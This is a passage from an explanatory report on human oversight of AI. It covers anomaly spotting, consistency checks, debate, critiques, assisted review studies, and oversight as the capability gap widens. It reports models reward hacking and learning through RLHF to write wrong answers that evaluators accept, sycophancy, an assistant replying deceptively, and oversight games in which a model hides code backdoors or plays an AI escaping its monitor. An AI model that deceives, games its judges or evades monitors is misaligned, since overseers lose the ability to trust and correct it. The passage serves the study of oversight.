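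Training that does not focus on particular threats might generalise better. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* reports that such training made volunteers more sensitive in a simulated baggage search. Reviewers of AI might similarly benefit from studying a system's ordinary outputs until unusual ones stand out, though this would not help them catch wrong answers that look ordinary.

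### A fault in a child-welfare score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* provides favourable evidence from a real workplace. It studied workers employed by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to follow up. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 using public records about the family. A fault made some database queries return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none.

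The workers were less likely to follow a score when the fault had made it wrong. The tool marked reports for investigation when the risk of a child's removal from home was highest, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of the marked reports, but 57% of those marked by mistake. They investigated reports that should have been marked about equally often whether the displayed score was correct or more than 12 points too low.

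Later outcomes suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county offered services in more than half of the cases where the true score was higher, compared with 15% of the others. However, workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

The study only partly supports anomaly spotting, because the workers may not have noticed anything odd about the scores. They knew what the caller had said and could open the family's records, which contained the correct entries. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. So they could have formed their own view of each family and given the score less weight when the two differed. The paper raises the question of whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

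The workers also saw only the score, not the entries behind it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that showing the entries might have exposed the fault or persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the original records. Someone who knew nothing about child welfare could have found the fault by counting how often each entry was zero and comparing those counts with earlier records.

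### Checking a chess engine without knowing the best move

A reviewer can also look for contradictions by asking a system related questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from the fact that people can know how two right answers must be related without knowing either answer. A forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the first round. If the second figure is 40%, at least one forecast is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

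Researchers tested the method on Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They changed positions in ways that should not affect the expected result and counted how often the rating changed substantially.

| Change | Why the expected result stays the same | Rating moved by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
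|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns and no castling | Direction matters only for pawns and castling | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | The rating already assumes best play | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | The game is the same with the colours reversed | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

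The first check used 200,000 artificial positions, and the others used 400,000 positions from a database of games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. A beginner could see from the two figures that something was wrong, even without knowing what Black should have played.

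Giving Leela enough computing power to search eight times as many positions cut the number of these failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them. A search program designed to look for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also failed each type of check in some positions.

A large violation of a strict rule is almost never a false flag, because at least one of the outputs must be wrong. But the method misses errors that are consistent. A bathroom scale that always adds three kilos passes every consistency check. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks does not earn a system absolute trust. The method also requires someone to ask the system the altered question, which a reviewer can't do if she receives only one finished output and a box to sign.

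Fixing one kind of contradiction may not fix others. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of various events and of their opposites. Each pair should add up to 100%, but 10.9% of pairs missed by more than 20 points. Instructing GPT-4 to consider both versions of the question together cut this to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. If developers train a system to pass a particular check, passing may therefore be weak evidence about the rest of its judgment.

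The method also works where nobody can observe the right answer, as in bail decisions. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an older language model, the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions altered to make each record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. A reviewer would have good reason to flag those decisions, even if she could not predict who would reoffend.

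### Experts in the field or experts in failure

A reviewer can spot some anomalies without knowing the field, and so need not be a doctor or a judge. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between experts in the field and people trained to detect AI failures. It suggests that in a hospital, one person might monitor the software's technical performance across many cases while doctors assess individual outputs.

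Experts in the field may find it hard to avoid re-judging every case. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the system's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The study was small and did not measure which approach caught the most errors.

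A failure specialist is less tempted to regrade the tests, since she may not know the subject. She is also more likely to know what data developers used to train the system and which faults it has shown elsewhere. A weak Go player who has learned about the ring attack is one such specialist. But a specialist who knows nothing about medicine won't notice that two drugs are dangerous together unless somebody has told her.

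Experts in the field should therefore write the rules and review cases that may be unlike those the system has encountered, while specialists watch the inputs and the overall pattern of outputs. Sterz and colleagues note that training overseers and showing them the system's confidence have helped in some studies but not consistently.

### Who settles a flag

The worked example relied on a second reviewer who could tell right outputs from wrong ones. Passing the flag to a more senior person does not help if she is also less accurate than the system. In the London breast-screening study, pairs of experienced readers took the second look and dismissed 93 of the system's correct warnings.

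Reviewers can settle some flags without anyone more competent than the system, because they don't have to overrule it on the evidence it already had. If the patient's weight is missing, a nurse can weigh him and run the program again. If a chess engine contradicts itself, its operator can let it search longer. A doctor who is unsure about a diagnosis can order a test, which gives both her and the system new evidence.

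A flag for an unfamiliar type of case is different, because the system may not outperform the reviewer on such cases. A program that outperforms doctors on adults may do worse than a newborn specialist on premature babies. The hospital should then ask the specialist to decide, but besides knowing that the program wasn't trained on such babies, she needs evidence that it is unreliable for them.

Flags are hardest to act on when they show that an output is wrong, or probably wrong, but not what should replace it. One option is a cautious default, such as giving no more of a medicine until the next blood test. The organisation can choose the default in advance by comparing the harm of a delay with the harm of the errors it expects to catch. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that overseers refer risks they cannot deal with to people such as the developers, who may be able to correct the fault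 for future cases.

Sometimes no default is safe. If a program that dispatches ambulances sends one to an unexpected hospital, delaying the patient to investigate could be worse than taking them to either hospital. Unless the reviewer can point to something as clear as a closed road or a wrong address, she will probably do best to let the ambulance go and report the case afterwards.

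## Giving the reviewer help: critiques, debate and divided tasks

A reviewer who suspects that an output is wrong, but can't work out what is right, might be able to review it with better tools. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people judge AI output that they could not judge reliably unaided. Checking an answer, such as a finished sudoku, is often easier than producing it, and AI may make checking easier still. A person would need several days to check a thousand finished grids, but if a program flags two fours in the seventh row of grid 412, she can confirm that mistake in seconds.

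She doesn't have to trust the program, because she can see the two fours for herself. This kind of help is attractive for an outclassed reviewer, who often can't tell when to trust a system. But it has to lead her to something she can check. A program's prediction that a loan applicant will probably default only gives her another opinion to weigh.

### How the methods work

A *critique* is a model's list of possible problems in an output. The reviewer checks each one instead of searching the whole output. If a critique identifies an input likely to crash a long computer program, she might only need to run the program on that input.

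In a *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Each model can help its case by exposing the other's mistakes, which should narrow the dispute to something the judge can settle. Suppose two accountants disagree about whether a company made a profit, and the judge can't read a balance sheet. The accountants find they agree on eleven months of the year and on every invoice but one in the twelfth. The judge then only has to check whether that invoice is for £4,000 or £40,000.

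*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a proof by Irving and colleagues that if both sides in a debate argue as well as possible, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The proof treats the judge as an algorithm that makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person checking the claims of a single model and allows for human mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly.

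A third approach is to divide the task into parts that a person can judge and combine the answers. To check the claim that a bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in Europe, a reviewer could look up the year and the lengths of older bridges. This works only if the parts cover the whole question, since nobody will check a missing part.

### Tests that experts grade

Researchers can test these methods on questions that experts can answer but the reviewers can't. In a design called *sandwiching*, non-experts use the help being tested to oversee a model that knows more than they do. Experts then grade the result, or the researchers compare it with an answer key. If the non-experts reach the experts' standard, the help has made up for their lack of expertise. The design can't show whether the help would work with a system that no expert can grade.

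Debate experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges do worse with a consultant than with a debate, and human consultants often mislead them by obscuring the relevant evidence. But a judge who always believes such a consultant will be right only 50% of the time, a score far easier to beat than that of a judge who always accepts the output of an accurate system.

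### Critics and cross-examination

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports. Whether critiques remain useful therefore depends on whether models' ability to criticise improves faster than their answers become harder to criticise. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform the AI alone.

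Bowman and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2022, when people who discussed difficult questions with a language model scored higher than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed their data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's, which works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

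*Confirmation bias* then reports a new experiment with questions chosen to rule this out. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time unaided and 71% after questioning the model, so they would have done better, at 75%, by always accepting its answer.

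The model's own answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Cross-examination can therefore work even for people who know little about the subject. But participants' overall score implies that they got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. Their catch rate was only about twice their false-override rate, and it needed to be three times as high for them to break even.

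Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

A critic may be more useful while developers are still training a system. Training often rewards a system when a judge approves of its answers, so the system can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is a form of *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

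The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and did not fall afterward. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. But without a word limit, the critic won almost every dispute by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. The experiment had no human judges, who may have different weaknesses.

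### Debate before a less informed judge

In the early debate experiments that worked, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger models helped weaker judges in this situation, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even when they argued for the wrong answer.

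But the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting the hidden text. In another 2024 paper, a team led by Kenton found that debate did not consistently help when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A doctor reviewing a program's reading of an X-ray is usually in the same position as that judge, since she can see the whole image but can't interpret it as well as the program can.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

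Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after a conversation with a single consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started lower, possibly by chance, which gave it more room to improve. Even after the debate, its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining the votes of several judges, with different weights, gave better results, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. When the researchers asked people about a related claim instead of the one debated, the improvement was not statistically significant.

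Some of the models that served as judges had far more knowledge than the people did. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.9% of the time before reading any debate and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar gap on claims about COVID-19. After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time.

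Asking GPT-5.2 directly would have produced the right answer more often than having a person judge a debate. A human judge makes more sense if people can't trust the models to answer honestly. Some debaters in these experiments had to defend false statements, but the experiments did not test a system that was trying to deceive its overseers for its own reasons.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

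Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI tool's output help reviewers and which mislead them. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A separate AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The checker was correct on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

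The checker's confidence was the share of its repeated attempts that reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, people's majority vote was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People were less accurate than the checker on average, but they could still improve the results because its confidence showed which sentences to give them.

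The researchers then showed people different parts of the checker's output for the difficult sentences. With only the search results and quotations, people were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the checker had judged correctly, up from 71.3% without help, and did no worse on the sentences it had misjudged. When people also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy on the correctly judged sentences rose to 86%, but they did significantly worse on the misjudged ones than people without help. Showing people a case for each side, as in a one-round debate, made little difference either way, perhaps because people ignored the cases.

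When a reviewer has to sign off on an output, a checking tool could show her quotations about the case without its own verdict. She has to see the output she is approving, but not the tool's opinion of it. She can read the facts for herself in the quotations, and adding a verdict would mainly give her a reason to agree with it.

When a larger group judged the difficult sentences with the quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and people and the checker together reached 90.3% without quotations. By then the quotations no longer helped, and the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

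### Dividing the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods where people were further behind the model. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people without special expertise was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Using confidence to choose between the human and model answers raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The model was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

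Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

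In the other kind of help, the model divided each question into about nine parts and passed roughly a fifth of them to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on facts that people could look up, but lowered it by 41.7 points on GPQA, the doctoral-level science test. These figures are rough because there were few questions of each kind. The paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the model's proposed answers to the parts, so it is hard to tell how independent their answers were.

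Dividing the question made no difference in detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an assistant might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. A reviewer could have answered them all correctly without considering the behavior she was supposed to judge.

### Opportunity and risk

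Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, built on both studies with a larger set of tasks related to AI safety. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI system's message was deceptive. Three people judged each item without help, and others judged it with one of two kinds of help. The most common answer counted as the group's answer.

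The study uses two measures to compare people with a model:

- *Opportunity* is the share of all items on which people are right and the model is wrong.
- *Risk* is the share on which the model is right and people are wrong.

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Both were right on about 49.8% of items, only people on 12.7% (the opportunity), only Sonnet on 15.5% (the risk), and neither on about 22.0%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

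People were also more useful partners for Sonnet than Gemini 3 Flash was. Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall, but people corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that the errors of people and machines overlap less than those of two machines.

### What happened when people had help

In one kind of help, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people wouldn't just take the first one. In the other kind, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could change Gemini's answers and reviewed the final result.

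People became worse at catching a model's errors when it suggested answers or divided the task for them. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's suggested answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when Gemini divided the task. On items the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's.

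The table shows what the catch rates and false-override rates would have been in these results if people's answers had always replaced the model's. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and help | Overall accuracy | Catch rate | False-override rate | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 62.5% | 36.7% | 23.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Sonnet, suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16.4% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
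| Gemini, no help | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22.4% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini, divided task | 64.5% | 21.8% | 10.9% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Dividing the task brought people above the break-even point because they overrode far fewer correct answers, so this help was slightly worthwhile if every mistake does equal harm. But an organisation that employs a reviewer to catch dangerous errors would lose about 40% of the corrections she would have made without help. When people judged detailed plans for the robot, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with a divided task.

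One conversation in the study shows how this can happen. An AI assistant told a user that people in their demographic were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which presumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people without help recognised the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's suggested answers included the correct one, but also a plausible argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong answer.

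People often missed a correct suggestion. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one, which is worse than chance. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons for the wrong answer were probably more convincing.

Divided tasks often left the person little to do. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People were mostly reviewing Gemini's answers, which is close to ordinary sign-off.

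The comparison is observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to them at random. People who had help may have differed from those who didn't. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, while 43 judged them as divided tasks. The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the models used for comparison could on two of the datasets. Accuracy on one of these, a set of factual questions, fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions. Some of the harm may have come from using an assistant that was worse than the model on which the researchers measured people's corrections.

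### Whether better help could keep the corrections

On 127 of every 1,000 items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, which gives some reason to hope that people might correct some of Sonnet's errors if given the right help. Shi and colleagues tested only two of many possible kinds of help. Neither showed people evidence without proposed answers, the form that worked best for Jain and colleagues. Shi and colleagues consider successfully combining people and AI a feasible engineering goal.

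But the size of the opportunity partly reflects how they chose the tasks. They kept only datasets on which a model scored below 70% in an initial test, and they most often rejected a dataset because the model did too well. The model scored 95.8% on one rejected dataset, which tested finding hidden malicious code, so a reviewer could have corrected at most 4.2% of the items. On the tasks that remained, people were nearly as accurate as the models. In the study by Xu and colleagues, where the model led by 19 points, the opportunity was smaller (a later section looks at wider gaps).

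Knowing when to use people's answers is also hard. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or model alone, whichever was better. A reviewer deciding whether to override a system has the same problem. If the help she gets makes her agree with the system's errors, she has fewer corrections to offer.

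On a sceptical reading, help tends to make the reviewer's errors resemble the system's. The comparison in Shi and colleagues' study is weak, but other experiments also support this reading. Jain and colleagues found that people did worse on cases the checker got wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdict, and radiologists often adopted a system's worst errors. The problem seems most likely when the help comes from the system under review, since a model that gets a case wrong will probably repeat the error when it explains or divides the task.

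The evidence supports the hopeful reading best for factual claims, where a quotation can settle the question without the tool's opinion, though the tool may select misleading quotations. It is less clear what could serve the same purpose when a reviewer has to decide whether a message is deceptive. Shi and colleagues suggest that as systems improve, AI may have to produce evidence, tests or parts of a task that people can verify. The section on machine-written proofs and code covers a strong form of this.

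They also suggest asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them any help. That would at least record what the reviewer thought, so that somebody could follow up a disagreement, but it may not improve her final answer. Radiologists who read an X-ray first gained no more from the system's predictions than others did, and kidney specialists who answered first rejected many of GPT-5's correct suggestions.

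An organisation choosing a tool for its reviewers should therefore test it on outputs it knows are wrong and score those cases separately, because overall accuracy can hide a drop in the share of errors that reviewers catch. People who had help reviewing the household robot's plans judged the safe ones more accurately but let more of the unsafe ones through.

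## Oversight as the gap between reviewer and system widens

The experiments on assisted review needed experts or an answer key to grade the results. Neither would be available for a system far more capable than every expert. To study wider gaps, researchers have used weaker AI models to oversee stronger ones, which lets them vary the gap and still know the right answers.

### Rating the overseer and the system

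Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned oversight into games between language models. A "Guard" tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", named after the escape artist, tries to defeat it. They used four games:

- In *Mafia*, five villagers (the Guards) discuss and vote on which player is the secret Mafia member (Houdini), who eliminates one of them each night.
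- In *Debate*, the two debaters are Houdinis and the judge is a Guard.
- In *Backdoor Code*, Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In *Wargames*, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, based on its results against the other models. As in chess, the ratings predict who will win:

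Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower than Houdini wins about one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off once there is nothing left to learn. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however clever they are.

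In Debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters, so general ability favoured the Guard. General ability also helped the villagers in Mafia more than the Mafia member. In Backdoor Code, it helped Houdini more, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

### Overseeing in stages

A Guard that is too weak to oversee a system directly might oversee it in stages. It checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on, but every stage has to succeed for this to work.

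Suppose a Guard beats a Houdini of equal general ability 91% of the time, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. If the target system is 800 points ahead in general ability, overseeing it directly works 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two stages of 400 points raises the success rate to 25%, and four stages of 200 points raise it to 33%. Ten stages lower it to 23%, because there are more chances to fail.

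Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game when the target is 400 points ahead. With that number, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and less often against stronger targets. The Debate figure is misleadingly high because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

These percentages do not carry over to a hospital or a court. No people took part in the games, and nobody knows where a human reviewer would fall on the scale. The estimates extend straight lines fitted to the game results and assume that each stage succeeds or fails independently of the others. The researchers told every Houdini to defeat its overseer, which would make the results too pessimistic for a system that only makes mistakes. On the other hand, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person,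 and real debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

The differences between the games are more informative than the percentages. A larger gap hurts some kinds of oversight more than others, so an organisation that can choose what its reviewers do should look for tasks where being cleverer helps the overseer more than it helps the system.

### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A weak supervisor might also produce a good system without being able to check it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the strong model was at about GPT-4's level and the weaker one at about GPT-2's, and the strong model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*.

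Suppose a spelling teacher makes occasional random slips when marking. A pupil who has read thousands of books finds no pattern in the slips and goes on spelling those words correctly. But if the teacher always insists on "seperate", the pupil can learn that mistake as easily as any correct spelling. Similarly, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) explains that a student model inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best teacher. The paper cites Goel and colleagues (2025) as evidence that how much the student gains depends on how well it and the supervisor complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

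*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a formula from earlier work that links the gain to how far the student departs from its teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε)

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement between teacher and student is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12 plus the correction term ε. But such proofs often assume that the right rule is among those the student could learn. Without that assumption, a student could disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes.

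Later work suggests that a student can outperform its weaker teacher and still fall well short of what it could have learned. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak supervisors still do worse than students trained on correct answers, and that a supervisor's confident mistakes can do great damage when the student faces unfamiliar kinds of cases. According to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), directly imitating a weaker model holds a strong student back and damages abilities it already has.

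The "separate" kind of error is also common in practice. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that weak teachers and their data often have systematic biases, such as those linked to demographic groups. A wider gap between teacher and student may make this worse. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one explanation of weak-to-strong generalization, which is that the strong model cannot fit the weak model's mistakes. A much more capable student might be able to fit them.

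Even when the method works and the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, the supervisor still can't tell which of their disagreements the student is right about, so the method does little to help with sign-off.

### Training that selects for unnoticed errors

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. This allows reward hacking, because an error that nobody notices earns the same reward as a right answer.

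Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. A reviewer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. Training then removes 40 of the obvious errors, because people reliably marked them down. She now catches 8 of the 10 remaining obvious errors and 10 of the 50 subtle ones, so her catch rate falls to 30%, although she is as skilled and attentive as before. The model has still improved, since only 42 errors get past her instead of 50.

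The result is worse if the training disguises errors instead of removing them. If those 40 obvious errors become subtle, she catches only 26 of the 100. The model would then receive higher ratings without answering more questions correctly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They had people judge two small language models' outputs from before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Nobody knew which version of a model had produced an output.

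| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs rejected, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings specific to the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The last two columns cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. People approved more of the outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. On the first task, people did worse than they would have by guessing at random.

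In signal detection terms, the reviewers' sensitivity fell because the model's outputs had changed, not because the reviewers paid less attention. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the model was trained. On the programs, the students spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

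### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the original paper's training setup was unrealistic. In the question task, the software cut each passage so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

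They repeated the training for the middle row of the table with a newer model and these problems fixed. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and rewards rose with it. When they left out the information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as rewards rose. The newer model or their other changes may therefore explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the model for the other two rows, although about a third of the programming problems had also lost text.

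Wen and colleagues said that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything. This is true of many reviewers, but it does not justify withholding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The evaluators' results show that people can get worse at judging a model without putting in less effort, but the results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this.

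The corrected experiment is reassuring for cases where the judge has the evidence and can understand it. But a reviewer who is less competent than the system may have the whole passage and still be unable to tell which answer is right. The mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues is closer to that situation, because the weaker AI judge saw the full solutions and the model still learned to exploit the judge.

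Chandna and colleagues accept that training a model for approval can encourage it to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, so it validated users' grandiose claims instead of questioning them.

A sycophantic system is also hard to check by questioning it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may treat a request to reconsider as evidence that its first answer was wrong. If a reviewer asks "Are you sure?" and gets a different answer, she can't tell whether she has caught an error or talked the system out of a right answer. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time and, when challenged, changes its answer equally often whether it is right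 or wrong. If she challenges answers at random, 99 of every 100 reversals will replace a right answer. The paper attributes this behaviour to RLHF, but this is an inference because the researchers could not examine the models' internals.

### More output than anyone can check

Reviewers also need time, and AI agents leave them less of it. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can meaningfully review them.

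Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 200 actions a day. If checking an action takes 20 seconds, checking all 10,000 would take almost 56 hours. One reviewer working for eight hours without a break could check about one in seven. If she picked them at random and never made a mistake, she would catch about a seventh of the errors. If the agents became ten times as fast, she would catch about one in 70.

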